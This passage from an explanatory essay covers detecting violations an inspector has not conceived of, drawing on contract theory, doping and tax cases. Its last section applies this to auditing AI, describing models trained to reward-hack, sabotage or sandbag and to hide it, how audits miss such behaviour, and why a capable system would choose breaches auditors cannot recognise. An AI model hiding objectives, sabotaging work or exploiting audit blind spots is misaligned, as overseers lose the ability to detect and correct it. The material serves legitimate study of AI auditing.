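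The argument doesn't depend on what the other methods are, so it also applies to those the principal can't conceive of. The agent might, for example, know a way to produce 51 at no cost. It would then abandon the known method and earn 25.5. The principal would also get 25.5, which is less than the 50 she had hoped for but still meets her guarantee.

If the agent's share is α, its expected pay is at least 100α − 25, and the principal receives (1 − α)/α times as much as the agent. Her guarantee is therefore

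(1 − α)/α × (100α − 25).

| Agent's share | Principal's profit if the agent uses the known method | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 11.7 |
| 40% | 60 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 40 | 23.3 |
| 75% | 25 | 16.7 |

If the agent's share is small, it has so little to lose that it will switch to a much worse method, but a large share is expensive. The best share is the square root of cost divided by expected output, which here is √(25/100), or one half.

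Other contracts can also give a guarantee, but usually a weaker one. Suppose the known method produces exactly 100, and the principal pays a bonus of 50 for any output of at least 80. The agent again earns 25 after costs with the known method. But suppose the agent also knows a free gamble that produces 80 with probability 0.51 and nothing otherwise. The gamble earns the agent 25.5 on average, so it chooses the gamble, and the principal gets an average of only 0.51 × 30 = 15.3. If she had offered half the output instead, the gamble would have earned the agent only 20.4 on average, and it would have kept to the known method.

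Carroll proves that no contract guarantees the principal more profit than the best fixed share of output. The proof uses a curve of the agent's pay against output. An unknown action can mix outputs at random, so it can reach any point on the curve or between parts of it. Among the points that pay the agent enough to be worth choosing, the principal's worst case is the one where output is lowest relative to pay. A straight line that passes through this point and never falls below the curve is also a contract. It pays the agent at least as much at every level of output, and it guarantees the principal at least as much profit. Removing any fixed payment from this contract leaves a simple share, which is better still for her.

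Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, later showed that the principal can do strictly better by choosing at random among several such shares, if she thinks randomising protects her against what she doesn't know. In Carroll's model, offering the agent a menu of contracts, in the hope that its choice will reveal what it can do, gives the principal no better guarantee than a single contract.

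### Harm that the payments don't measure

Carroll's guarantee covers only the output on which the payments depend. Suppose a city pays a contractor half the value of its waste removal. The contractor can treat the waste properly, for an output of 100 and a cost of 25. It then finds a way to dump the waste in a river at no cost. The dumping does 200 of damage that nobody measures. The contractor is still paid 50, and it saves the 25. The city's accounts show a profit of 50, well above the guarantee, but the city has lost 150 after the damage is counted.

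No other share would solve this, because the contractor gets the same pay for dumping as for treatment and so is always 25 better off dumping. The guarantee works because any unknown method that pays the agent well must also produce output for the principal. When harm is outside the measured output, a method can benefit the agent greatly while doing the principal great harm.

An inspectee may also want something that the contract doesn't provide, such as a weapon. Carroll allows for this by letting an action have a private benefit, which acts as a negative cost. If no action has a private benefit of more than B, the principal's best guarantee in the example becomes

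(10 − √(25 + B))².

With B = 11, the best share rises to 60% and the guarantee falls to 16. With B = 39, the best share is 80% and the guarantee is 4. With B = 75, there is no guarantee. Carroll warns that the model is unsuitable when an agent could gain a great deal from bad actions, for instance by stealing all the output. This rules out the model for many of the violations that inspectors worry about most.

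The city could start measuring the river and subtract any damage from the output. Dumping would then score 100 − 200 = −100 and earn the contractor nothing, so it would go back to treating the waste. But payments can't be negative, so the contractor may take risks whose losses fall on the city. Suppose a free method produces 100 with probability 0.51 and otherwise causes damage that brings the total to −1,000. The contractor receives half of any positive result, so it earns 25.5 on average from this method and prefers it to treatment. The city loses about 464 on average.

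To preserve a guarantee, the city has to pay the contractor a share of the amount by which the result exceeds the worst possible one. If the worst possible result is −L, Carroll's formula implies that the best guarantee is

125 − 10√(100 + L).

| Worst possible result | Contractor's share of anything above it | City's guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 |
| −21 | 45% | 15 |
| −44 | 42% | 5 |
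| −69 | 38% | −5 |
| −300 | 25% | −75 |

In effect, the city is paying the contractor not to cause damage, and the payments soon use up the benefit of hiring it. If the worst possible loss is more than about 56, the city would be better off without the contract.

If the contractor could pay for its own damage, the city could charge it a fixed fee of 75 and let it keep all gains and bear all losses. The known method would earn the contractor just enough to pay the fee, and the city would receive its 75 whatever other actions the contractor discovered. If the potential losses were large, the contractor would have to deposit enough money in advance to cover them. But a deposit covers only damage that somebody measures and traces to the contractor. If the city stopped testing the river, the contractor could dump the waste again and get its deposit back.

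## Getting others to reveal violations the inspector has not thought of

The inspectee, its staff, its suppliers or a competitor usually knows about a violation that the inspector has never conceived of. A contractor that dumps waste in a river, for example, knows about the dumping whether or not the city tests the water. The inspector would like someone who knows about the violation to explain it, but can't ask about something it has no concept of.

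Merely mentioning a possibility can be enough to reveal it. In *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, Pram and Schipper give the example of a builder who tells a buyer that digging near the railway station may or may not turn up a bomb from the Second World War. The statement is true whether or not there is a bomb, so it contains no information. But once aware of the possibility, the buyer can ask every bidder what a bomb would cost, and can draw conclusions if one of them refuses to answer.

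Piermont's *Iterated Revelation* (2024) points out that a person who can describe more can behave exactly like one who can describe less, and nobody can prove the difference. An inspector that hears nothing therefore can't tell whether the person is unaware of new violations or concealing them. People can't pretend to be more aware than they are, because they would have to describe something they can't describe, so a detailed account of a new violation shows that the speaker has the concept. The speaker may have made up a violation that wouldn't work, but the inspector can test that.

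### Letting the old contract stand

In Piermont's example, an investor relies on a broker. There are three assets, and the exchange rate is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable.

| Asset | Investor's payoff, favourable rate | Investor's payoff, unfavourable rate | Broker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The investor has never conceived of exchange rates changing, so he can only choose one asset and hold it whatever the rate. He picks B based on what each asset pays on average, which gives him 3 and the broker 2. If the broker explained exchange rates, he would hold A when the rate is favourable and B when it isn't. That would give him 5 and the broker 1, so she says nothing. Her silence leaves them both worse off than if he held C at the favourable rate and B at the unfavourable one, which would give him 4 and her 3.

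Piermont's solution is a procedure with a restriction on the investor:

1. The investor proposes a contract that he can already describe.
2. The broker may reveal something new. If she doesn't, the current contract takes effect.
3. The investor proposes another contract, using what he has just learned.
4. If the broker accepts it, it replaces the old one and they return to step 2. If she refuses, the old contract takes effect.

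The broker can now explain exchange rates safely, because she can always insist on the contract that gives her 2. The investor looks for the contract that is best for him among those that give her at least 2, and finds the one with C and B. (The March 2024 version of the paper names A and C here, but by its own payoffs that contract would give each of them only 2.)

The broker can gain more by revealing things slowly. Suppose the investor is also unaware of asset B at the start, so he begins with A.

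| What the broker reveals | Investor's payoff | Broker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 |
| Everything at once | 5 | 1 |
| Asset B only | 3 | 2 |
| Asset B, then exchange rates | 4 | 3 |

She mentions B first, so the payoff that the investor must protect rises from 0 to 2 before she tells him the rest. If he allowed only one round, she would reveal B and stop. Because of his limited awareness, he gets 1 less than he would if he learned everything at once.

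Piermont proves that this procedure can achieve anything that voluntary disclosure can achieve under any other scheme, provided that an expert who can describe more never ends up with less. The theorem also implies that a decision-maker who can't credibly promise to leave the old contract in place can't guarantee full revelation by any method. Piermont doubts, for instance, that a politician drafting a law could give a scientific adviser a believable veto.

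A cautious decision-maker, who wants the worst possible outcome to be as good as it can be, can propose the best contract available in each round as if nothing else were coming. This may be useful to an inspector because, unlike broad search, it doesn't require guessing what an unknown violation is worth.

### What the promise would cost an inspector

If the inspectee in the example with U explained the violation, a committed inspector would begin checking for U as well as K, and the inspectee's gain would fall from 8 per period to 0.

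Suppose the inspector instead promises that no inspectee will be worse off for revealing a violation. To keep the promise, the inspector pays the inspectee 8 per period for as long as the inspectee complies, and spends 0.37 per period on visits to check for both violations. If a payment of 1 costs the inspector 1, its total loss is about 8.4 per period, compared with 20.2 when it was unaware. With a slightly larger payment, the inspectee is better off revealing the violation.

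But the inspector doesn't know that U is worth 8, and the inspectee has an incentive to exaggerate. Any payment below about 19.8 leaves the inspector better off than before, so an inspectee who bargains well could take nearly all of the benefit. Other inspectees would also hear that the inspector pays to learn of violations, which gives them a reason to invent some.

Keeping the promise may be even harder. A government that learned of a hidden weapons plant would face strong pressure to punish the people who had built it, and the builders would know this before deciding whether to speak. Piermont's theorem implies that an inspector in that position can't expect to be told everything.

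### Who speaks up without a promise

Some people want to end the inspector's ignorance because it hurts them. Francetich and Schipper identify these people when the inspector is a buyer who doesn't know a contractor's costs and is unaware that some costs are possible.

Suppose that costs can be 1, 2 or 3 per unit, and the buyer has never conceived of a cost of 3. She offers a menu of contracts and lets the contractor choose. A contractor with low costs can pretend that his costs are higher, so she has to leave him enough profit that he has no reason to. Suppose she orders 6 units from a contractor whose cost is 2 and, once she knows that a cost of 3 is possible, 2 units from a contractor whose cost is 3.

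| Contractor's cost per unit | Profit while the buyer is unaware of cost 3 | Profit once she is aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | No acceptable contract | Just above 0 |

The most expensive contractor speaks up because he would otherwise get no work. The other two also want the buyer to know about him, because they look cheap by comparison. Francetich and Schipper show that disclosure can fail when there are more than three possible costs. The buyer may then concentrate on the expensive contractors and stop offering a contract that suits the cheapest.

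If the buyer is unaware only of unusually low costs, no contractor tells her about them. A contractor with such costs takes a contract meant for one with higher costs and keeps the difference. Contractors with higher costs also stay silent, because they would look worse in comparison.

An inspectee that uses U is like the cheap contractor, because it benefits from the inspector's unawareness. The expensive contractor is like an honest plant operator whose process leaves powder stuck in the pipes, and who wants the inspector to know this before the accounts show a shortfall. An inspector that waits for inspectees to volunteer information will therefore tend to hear innocent explanations. These are useful, but they add no violations to the inspector's list and make it more willing to excuse a discrepancy.

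Sellers are similarly selective about what they reveal. Li and Schipper (2026), in *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions*, consider a seller who knows about features of an object that bidders have never thought of. If she must mention a feature to all bidders or none, and gives no details, she mentions it exactly when its expected value is positive. The features she conceals lower the object's value on average, so an unaware winner pays more than he would if he knew about them.

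A seller's silence about rights of way can make a property buyer suspicious only if the buyer has heard of rights of way.

### When several parties each know something

An inspector may be able to consult several companies, each aware of something the others have missed. Pooling their knowledge is difficult without payments. In another of Piermont's examples, two people each know of a plan the other has never conceived of. Each plan is worth 1 to the person who knows about it and 2 to the other. If both reveal their plans, only one can go ahead, and the person who suggested it gets 1. That person would have done better to say nothing and get 2 from the other's plan. No rule can both make good use of everything they reveal and give both of them a reason to reveal it.

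Pram and Schipper use payments to get around this. In their mechanism, each party reports what it knows to a mediator, who combines the reports and sends everyone the full list of considerations. The parties then expand their reports to cover the items they had missed. If everyone reports truthfully, the process ends after at most three stages.

For example, suppose one contractor considers items a and b and prices a project at 64, while a rival considers b and c and prices it at 67. Once the mediator tells both about all three items, the first contractor adds 16 for c, bringing its price to 80. A buyer who had accepted the original bid of 64 would have faced the missing 16 later, perhaps as a cost overrun.

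The payments compensate a party for what it loses by speaking. Suppose two people bid in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. One knows about a valuable feature of the object and would pay 2. The other doesn't know about it and bids 1, but the object would be worth 3 to her if she did. If the informed bidder keeps quiet, he wins and gains 1. If he mentions the feature, she outbids him and he gains nothing. Under Pram and Schipper's rules, she pays 2 for the object and another 1 to him, so he gains 1 whether or not he speaks, and the object goes to the person who values it more.

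The reward goes only to a party that reports everything on the final list before any other party does. The two contractors in the earlier example would get nothing, since neither had all three items. Each still has a reason to report fully, because a party that is unaware of an item can't imagine a rival reporting it. A party that suspects it has missed something may be less willing to take part, since it might have to pay another party's reward. Pram and Schipper avoid this problem in a version for procurement, where the buyer pays the reward.

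The reward has to cover the most that a party could have gained by feigning ignorance, so information is expensive to buy from whoever profits from a violation. A company that uses U needs at least 8 per period to reveal it. A competitor that knows about U but doesn't use it may ask for little more than the cost of writing a report, and may be glad to see a cheating rival stopped. An inspector should therefore ask the whole industry.

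### Rewards for insiders

Employees can also reveal violations, and offering them a reward can deter violations even if nobody claims it. Suppose U works only if at least five people know about it. The inspector promises a reward R to the first person who explains any violation that isn't on its list. The inspectee must then make silence worth at least R to each of the five, because any of them could claim the reward.

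A gain of 8 in every period is worth 800 to the patient inspectee of the earlier example. Paying five people to keep quiet costs 5R, so a reward above 160 makes U unprofitable. The calculation doesn't depend on what U is or whether an inspection could detect it, so it works for any violation worth up to 800 that needs five people.

This approach assumes that the five employees understand what they are part of, but an inspectee can divide the work so that each employee sees only a harmless piece. The employees must also trust the inspector to pay, and a payment of 160 may not make up for losing a career. If the inspectee needs no accomplices, as an AI system might not, the inspector has nobody to reward.

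Rewards might also lead people to report irrelevant possibilities in order to be paid. Pram and Schipper suggest ignoring such reports when calculating payments, but the inspector would have to work out which ones they are. If checking a report costs 1 and one report in 50 describes a real violation, finding a violation costs 50 on average, plus the reward of 160. The total of 210 is about what the inspector loses from ten or eleven periods of undetected U, so the scheme could be worth running even if most reports are useless. Paying only after a test has confirmed the violation would discourage some of the useless reports.

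### A steroid in a syringe

Drug testers in sport received this sort of help in 2003. On 5 June, according to a timeline from the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA), an anonymous caller said that Victor Conte, who ran a California company called BALCO, was supplying athletes with an undetectable steroid. The next day, USADA received a syringe that the caller had sent overnight. The Daily Bruin's *Head of UCLA lab discovers previously untraceable steroid* (2003) reports that the syringe held only a few drops of residue.

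A laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, found an unidentified steroid within about two weeks and worked out its structure in July. The chemists named it tetrahydrogestrinone (THG) and developed a test for it. The caller, whom USADA described as a high-profile track and field coach, had also named athletes who were using it.

Normal tests, which look for particular substances, had missed THG. *In Vitro Androgen Bioassays as a Detection Method for Designer Androgens* explains that chemists could modify natural hormones to make an almost limitless number of steroids that are not on any list. A year earlier, the same laboratory had found another unmarketed steroid, norbolethone, in an athlete's urine. It could identify norbolethone from chemical data recorded during clinical trials in the 1960s. No such record existed for THG. According to *The Olympics and harm reduction?*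 (2012), a clandestine laboratory had designed it specifically for doping.

Testers therefore knew that designer steroids existed, but they did not have this molecule. A few drops of it allowed them to reopen old cases. USADA retested 350 urine samples from the national championships in June and 100 from tests outside competition, the Taipei Times (2003) reported, and found THG in samples from athletes whom the earlier tests had cleared. By January 2004, four American track and field athletes had tested positive, including the world indoor record holder at 1,500 metres and the national women's hammer champion, according to Arab News' *US Confirm Positive THG Test for Jacobs* (2004). Dwain Chambers, the European 100-metre champion, also tested positive and received a two-year ban.

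The rules helped too. THG wasn't on the list of banned substances, but the sport also banned substances related to those on it, according to Fox News' *Several Olympic Track Athletes Test Positive for Steroids*. Without that catch-all clause, the athletes could have argued that they had broken no rule.

Storing the samples made the tip far more valuable, and an inspector can use storage to deter violations that it can't yet detect. Suppose each use of U leaves a trace in a sealed sample, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will explain U before the inspector throws the sample away. If the explanation always leads to a successful test and the full penalty, each use carries a 20% risk of detection, which is more than the 1/6 needed to deter U. An inspectee that cares little about the future will be harder to deter, since the penalty may come years after the gain.

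The tip revealed one molecule, and a chemist could have responded by making another. Researchers have since tried a broader approach that looks for effects, as the biological passport does, by exposing a sample to cells that react to anything that acts like a male hormone. One such test, using yeast, confirmed that THG was a potent steroid, and another helped to detect it in urine.

### Compulsory disclosure of tax schemes

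Tax authorities have a similar problem with advisers who invent new ways to avoid tax, and some countries legally require advisers to disclose them. Since 2004, promoters of certain avoidance schemes in Britain have had to describe them to the tax authority soon after putting them on the market. The authority gives each scheme a number, which clients must enter on their tax returns.

The duty can apply to a scheme the authority hasn't thought of, because it can arise from the way a promoter sells the scheme, for instance if the promoter would want to hide it from competitors or could charge an unusually high fee for it. An official can apply these criteria without understanding how the scheme works.

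Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2012 that promoters had disclosed more than 2,000 schemes since the rules began, including over 100 new ones in each of the previous four years. The government used the disclosures to close loopholes, and promoters then designed new schemes. The figures can't show how many schemes promoters did not disclose.

A similar rule would probably help arms inspectors less. Promoters maintained that their schemes were legal, so disclosing one wasn't a confession. Changes to the law usually weren't retroactive, so promoters could keep the fees they had already earned. This is close to Piermont's condition that the person who reveals something must not be worse off. A scheme with hundreds of clients is also hard to keep secret, so a promoter that stayed silent risked exposure. But a state that disclosed a hidden weapons plant would be confessing to a serious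 breach, and few outsiders would know about the plant.

### Revealing a small violation to protect a large one

An inspectee can be paid for disclosing one violation while it continues to commit another. Suppose it has two violations that the inspector has never conceived of: U, which gains it 8 per period, and M, which gains it 30. It can commit only one violation per period and has been committing M. It now reveals U, and the inspector keeps its promise by paying it 8 per period to stop committing U, which it wasn't doing anyway. The inspectee carries on with M and gains 38 per period.

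This can't happen to Piermont's investor, because the broker has no use for an asset that the investor doesn't buy, whereas an inspectee can use a violation for as long as it stays secret. To learn about M as well, the inspector would have to offer at least 38 per period in total, and it doesn't know that there is another violation to learn about. Partial disclosure also occurs in two related models that Francetich and Schipper mention, in which someone delegates a decision to a more aware agent. The agent reveals only extreme actions in one model and only some of the contingencies in the other.

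Nor is disclosure good evidence of honesty. Suppose that half of the inspectees that know about U also have M. Those with M want to look cooperative, and 90% of them reveal U. Of the others, 30% do. Among the inspectees that reveal U, the share with M is then

0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 75%.

An inspector that relaxed after such a disclosure would be easing its scrutiny of the wrong people. If the two rates were reversed, the share would be 25%, and the inspector cannot tell which case it is in.

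It can make the tactic riskier by requiring an inspectee to return every payment if another concealed violation comes to light. After ten periods at 8 each, the inspectee would have 80 to lose on top of the penalty of 40. The deterrence threshold for M would drop from 43% (30/70) to 20% (30/150). This helps substantially, but only if something might expose M, such as an employee who talks or a stored sample that someone later learns to interpret.

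Still, a disclosure made in bad faith can describe a real violation. The inspector can add U to its list and stop anyone else from using it, as long as it doesn't cut back on broad search or rewards for insiders to do so. Reports from competitors need the same caution. A coach who exposes a rival's steroid has no reason to mention one that his own athletes take, and if every company in an industry profits from the same violation, none of them gains by revealing it.

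## Auditing AI systems that can act outside the auditor's concepts

In the cases so far, someone could eventually explain the violation to the inspector. Veterans of the American calutron programme recognised Iraq's machines from photographs, and chemists worked out the structure of THG from a few drops in a syringe. An AI system more capable than its auditors might break its terms in a way no human expert could explain.

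### Why a superintelligence would have options that people miss

Yudkowsky's essay *Cognitive uncontainability* (Arbital, 2015) is an early version of this argument. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. For example, a novice playing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but can be sure that it won't knock over the pieces.

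Chess programs are hard to predict because they play better than people do. Anyone who could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. But a novice who knows the rules can list every legal move. The novice is uncertain only about which one the program will choose, and inspection theory can handle that kind of uncertainty, at least in principle.

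Yudkowsky's stronger case involves an agent that knows facts people don't. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house might have thought of running river water through it, but would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution. *Strong uncontainability*, a related article, lists some of the knowledge they lacked, such as how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. An inspector who lacks the concept of a hidden production line is better off, because they would probably learn it from seeing the line.

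An auditor can know a system's goal and still fail to predict its methods. For example, an auditor might correctly expect a superintelligence to seek more computing power, whatever its final goal, without foreseeing how it would do so. The superintelligence might even exploit physical effects that nobody has discovered. Yudkowsky points out that a system that isn't cleverer than people overall can also surprise them if it searches among options that they find hard to explore.

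The argument draws partly on how little people know about some domains and partly on history. Human psychology, for example, is complicated, and people have often been surprised by new ways of exploiting it, so there may be more to find. People in the 10th century could not have anticipated the 20th, even though they were the same species as the people who lived in it, and people today have no special reason to think they are the first to know all the laws of nature.

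### How far the argument goes

The historical comparison proves less than it seems, because the 20th century's advantage came from hundreds of years of experiments as well as from thinking. A superintelligence would also need evidence before it could exploit an unknown law, but it might find that evidence in existing data or run its own experiments. The need for evidence might therefore delay the discovery of new options, but it wouldn't rule them out.

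People also understand some domains well enough to know firm limits on what any agent can do in them. Even a perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. *Strong uncontainability* gives an example from chemistry, where even an arbitrarily clever agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. It also mentions the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of alien civilisations. This absence would be even harder to explain if any agent could discover how to travel faster than light, which is weak evidence that even the most powerful possible agents have limits.

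Yudkowsky replies that every game and computer is part of the real world, which is far more complicated than tic-tac-toe. A tic-tac-toe program might use its computer's transistors as a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

In an assessment published in September 2026, the AI company Anthropic described cybersecurity tests in which its models believed they were in a simulation but broke into real systems. A configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. The tests' design had not allowed for this outcome, although any engineer would have understood it.

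The objection from well-understood domains still matters for auditing, because checks on effects work only if every harmful option must change something measurable, as making a bomb uses up plutonium. *Strong uncontainability* asks whether people could create a similar situation by confining an AI system to a computer whose connections to the world are so narrow that few interesting options remain. It does not settle how confident anyone could be of success under the best conditions, but gives 20% and 80% as two possible answers.

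### Three grades of breach

An unconceived violation may be more or less difficult for people to recognise. The air conditioner can illustrate three grades.

An explainable breach is one that people recognise once somebody shows it to them. An engineer today who had never heard of air conditioning could understand a description of it. THG and the "frozen" hake in Chile were both explainable breaches.

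People can detect a breach without understanding how it works if they can see its effects. Someone from the 11th century would feel the cold in an air-conditioned room without understanding the machine.

In an unrecognised breach, people miss both the method and the harm. Many early air conditioners contained gases that damage the ozone layer when they escape, and nobody knew this for decades. The person from the 11th century could have owned one for a lifetime without noticing anything wrong.

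| Grade of breach | Remedies that can work | Why they can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable | Broad search, red teams, stored evidence, disclosure and rewards | Nobody finds it, or nobody who knows about it speaks |
| Visible by its effects | Accounts, other measurements, payments tied to results, clauses that ban an effect | The harm falls outside what people measure, or the system controls the measurement |
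| Unrecognised | Allow-lists, and limits on what the system can reach or gain | Permitted actions combine in a harmful way, or the limits have a gap |

The remedies for unrecognised breaches all work by restricting the system in advance, so they don't require auditors to recognise the harm.

The grade of a breach depends on the audience and the time available to teach them. With enough teaching, a person from the 11th century could learn how an air conditioner works, and the breach would become explainable. The question of *strong uncontainability* is whether a superintelligence would have powers that nobody could explain to people even after they had seen them, just as nobody can explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

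A system that can choose between the grades will choose the one that auditors handle worst. Suppose that it has one violation of each grade, and that each has the payoffs of U, a gain of 8 undetected and a loss of 40 detected. (For an AI system, the loss might be retraining or withdrawal from use, which deters only a system that wants to avoid it.) Audits catch the explainable breach half the time and the breach visible by its effects 30% of the time. They catch the unrecognised breach only through a lucky false alarm, 5% of the time. The system then expects to gain

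8 − 48 × 0.05 = 5.6

from the unrecognised breach and to lose from the others. Auditors could raise their success on the other two grades to 90%, and the system would still gain 5.6.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Most experiments with current AI systems concern explainable breaches. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask other people to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, or earning a high score in ways its designers did not intend, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

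Marks and colleagues introduced a technique in which auditors make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide something when it writes as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as the user. The result of an auditing game can also depend on how much access the auditors have. In a game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), auditors had to identify models that were deliberately underperforming, and seeing only the models' replies was not enough.

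People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore repeated the game with AI agents as the auditors (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*). Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger set of games around 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of flattering the user. They used two methods to train in each behaviour and two to teach the model not to confess, with one model for each combination, or 56 in total.

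The auditor was another language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each investigation, it questioned the model at length and then made 10 guesses about the hidden behaviour. The investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
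| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied replies for which the auditor supplies the opening words | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools worked by trying many different prompts, much like a broad search. Their advantage was mostly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it. The models that were hardest to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

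Detection rates also differed greatly between behaviours, which the averages don't show. The auditor found flattery easily, but in one set of 16 investigations, ordinary conversation exposed a model's hostility to AI regulation only once. That detection rate, about 6%, would be too low to deter a violation with U's payoffs.

Auditors often had the evidence they needed but did not think of the right explanation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A tool that reads a model's internal activity detected features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about coding. Another model became much more enthusiastic as conversations went on. The summaries described this directly, but the auditor misread it as an attempt to please the user. Sheshadri and colleagues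 conclude that the right hypothesis is hard to think of but easy to check.

As with any test that uses planted flaws, these success rates apply only to behaviours that the researchers had conceived of.

### A search for anything odd

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. One of the researchers, who did not know which models were which, then had two hours to review the results.

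The researcher identified all five models correctly and put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs. The automated auditor's own report and average scores exposed only one of them. The auditor had usually marked the incriminating conversations correctly, but they were hard to pick out among thousands of others, many of which showed ordinary erratic behaviour.

The automated auditor scored each conversation for several kinds of misconduct and for "unprompted bizarre behavior". The researcher found many of the incriminating examples by reading conversations that scored high for bizarreness. This category is a catch-all, so a conversation can score high without fitting any named offence. But the researcher knew that some of the models were saboteurs, and the models had not been trained to hide it. Treutlein and colleagues note that subtler sabotage, or a model that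 noticed the audit, could have been harder to catch.

An auditor can also start from a broad category and get the specific items from the model. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for topics that a model refuses to discuss. Their program forces the model to begin its answer as if it were listing forbidden topics, then uses each listed topic to start another question. A separate step checks that the model actually refuses requests about the topic.

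The researchers first tried this on a model with 36 known topics in its safety training. The program recovered at least 30 of them, compared with 28 for asking the model directly. It was more useful on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, where it found politically sensitive topics that direct questions missed. Perplexity had modified this model to remove the censorship, and Perplexity's fixed test showed none left, but the program found censored topics in a compressed version of the modified model. The researchers did not have to list the topics in advance, but they did have to know that models can refuse to answer.

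Another method changes the model slightly instead of questioning it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes how training a restricted part of a model on a small, fixed set of examples can reveal a hidden behaviour. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, and the examples don't need to resemble it closely. So far the method has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has properly compared it with other auditing methods.

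### How much an auditor can promise

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an outside audit of an AI company can justify.

| Level | Typical access and duration | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of testing, with limited non-public information | Any deliberate concealment, and abilities that only sophisticated testing brings out |
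| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, with partial access to the system's internals and interviews with staff | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas that the auditors did not sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to every model | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including tests of hardware and short-notice inspections | Completely new evasion techniques, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

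Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for the most capable AI systems generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. The two highest levels were not yet feasible in January 2026.

AAL-4 would combine many of the remedies that inspectors use elsewhere. The teams would share no resources that could make them all fail together, employees could earn rewards for reporting undisclosed computing, and specialists would attack the verification equipment to look for weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues describe the result as good enough for a treaty, but they make an exception for evasion techniques that well-funded designers of the verification system have never thought of.

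That gap may be acceptable for an ordinary company, whose employees have roughly the same concepts as the auditors and would need time and effort to invent a new evasion technique. It matters more if a superintelligence invents the technique. The levels also mainly measure how well an audit resists deception by the company, but a company could answer every question honestly and still not know what its model can do. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best AI alignment methods among the uncertainties that remain at AAL-3.

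### What an auditor can tell apart

An auditor can't respond to a difference that it doesn't perceive. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) builds a mathematical theory of evaluation on this point. The theory represents an evaluator as a partition of all possible inputs into groups. The evaluator can tell apart inputs from different groups but not those from the same group.

Let P(s) be what the evaluator perceives when it receives input s. Its verdict can depend on s only through P(s), so it has the form g(P(s)) for some rule g. If P(s) = P(t), then

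g(P(s)) = g(P(t)),

and the evaluator must give s and t the same verdict. For an auditor without the concept of U, a report of compliance and a report that contains traces of U may fall into the same group. No change to the rule g will then separate them.

Mahran gives an example with 20 inputs. Each is a worked solution to a problem, with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. A judge looks only at the final answer, so it partitions the inputs into 10 groups of two. The judge tests an examinee by sending it a solution and asking for an equivalent one back. The judge accepts any reply it can't tell apart from the solution it sent.

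An examinee that misreads every 8 as a 3 gives the same reply to both, so it must fail one of them if the judge tries both. Another examinee, which reads the final answers correctly but ignores the reasoning, passes all 20 tests, as does a more perceptive examinee that also checks the reasoning.

The judge can conclude from a perfect score that the examinee distinguishes at least the 10 answers. It can't conclude that the examinee distinguishes nothing more, since both examinees that passed would get the same marks from this judge. Testing therefore establishes only a lower bound on what an examinee can distinguish. More questions from the same judge don't change this, but a judge that read the reasoning could raise that bound.

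The same approach shows that a new monitor adds something exactly when it separates two inputs that no existing monitor separates. Suppose a second judge reads only the reasoning. Together, the two judges can separate all 20 solutions, although neither could do so alone. A second judge that checked only whether the final answer was odd or even would add nothing, because the original judge already separates odd answers from even ones. Adding 100 copies of the original judge would not help either.

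An evaluator also can't discover its own blind spots from inputs it sees one at a time. If the judge receives a valid solution and later a flawed one, and both end in 7, it can't tell them apart. If somebody presents the two side by side, the pair is a new input, and the judge may detect the difference. In an audit, this kind of comparison is how an explainable breach becomes recognisable.

The theory makes several simplifying assumptions:

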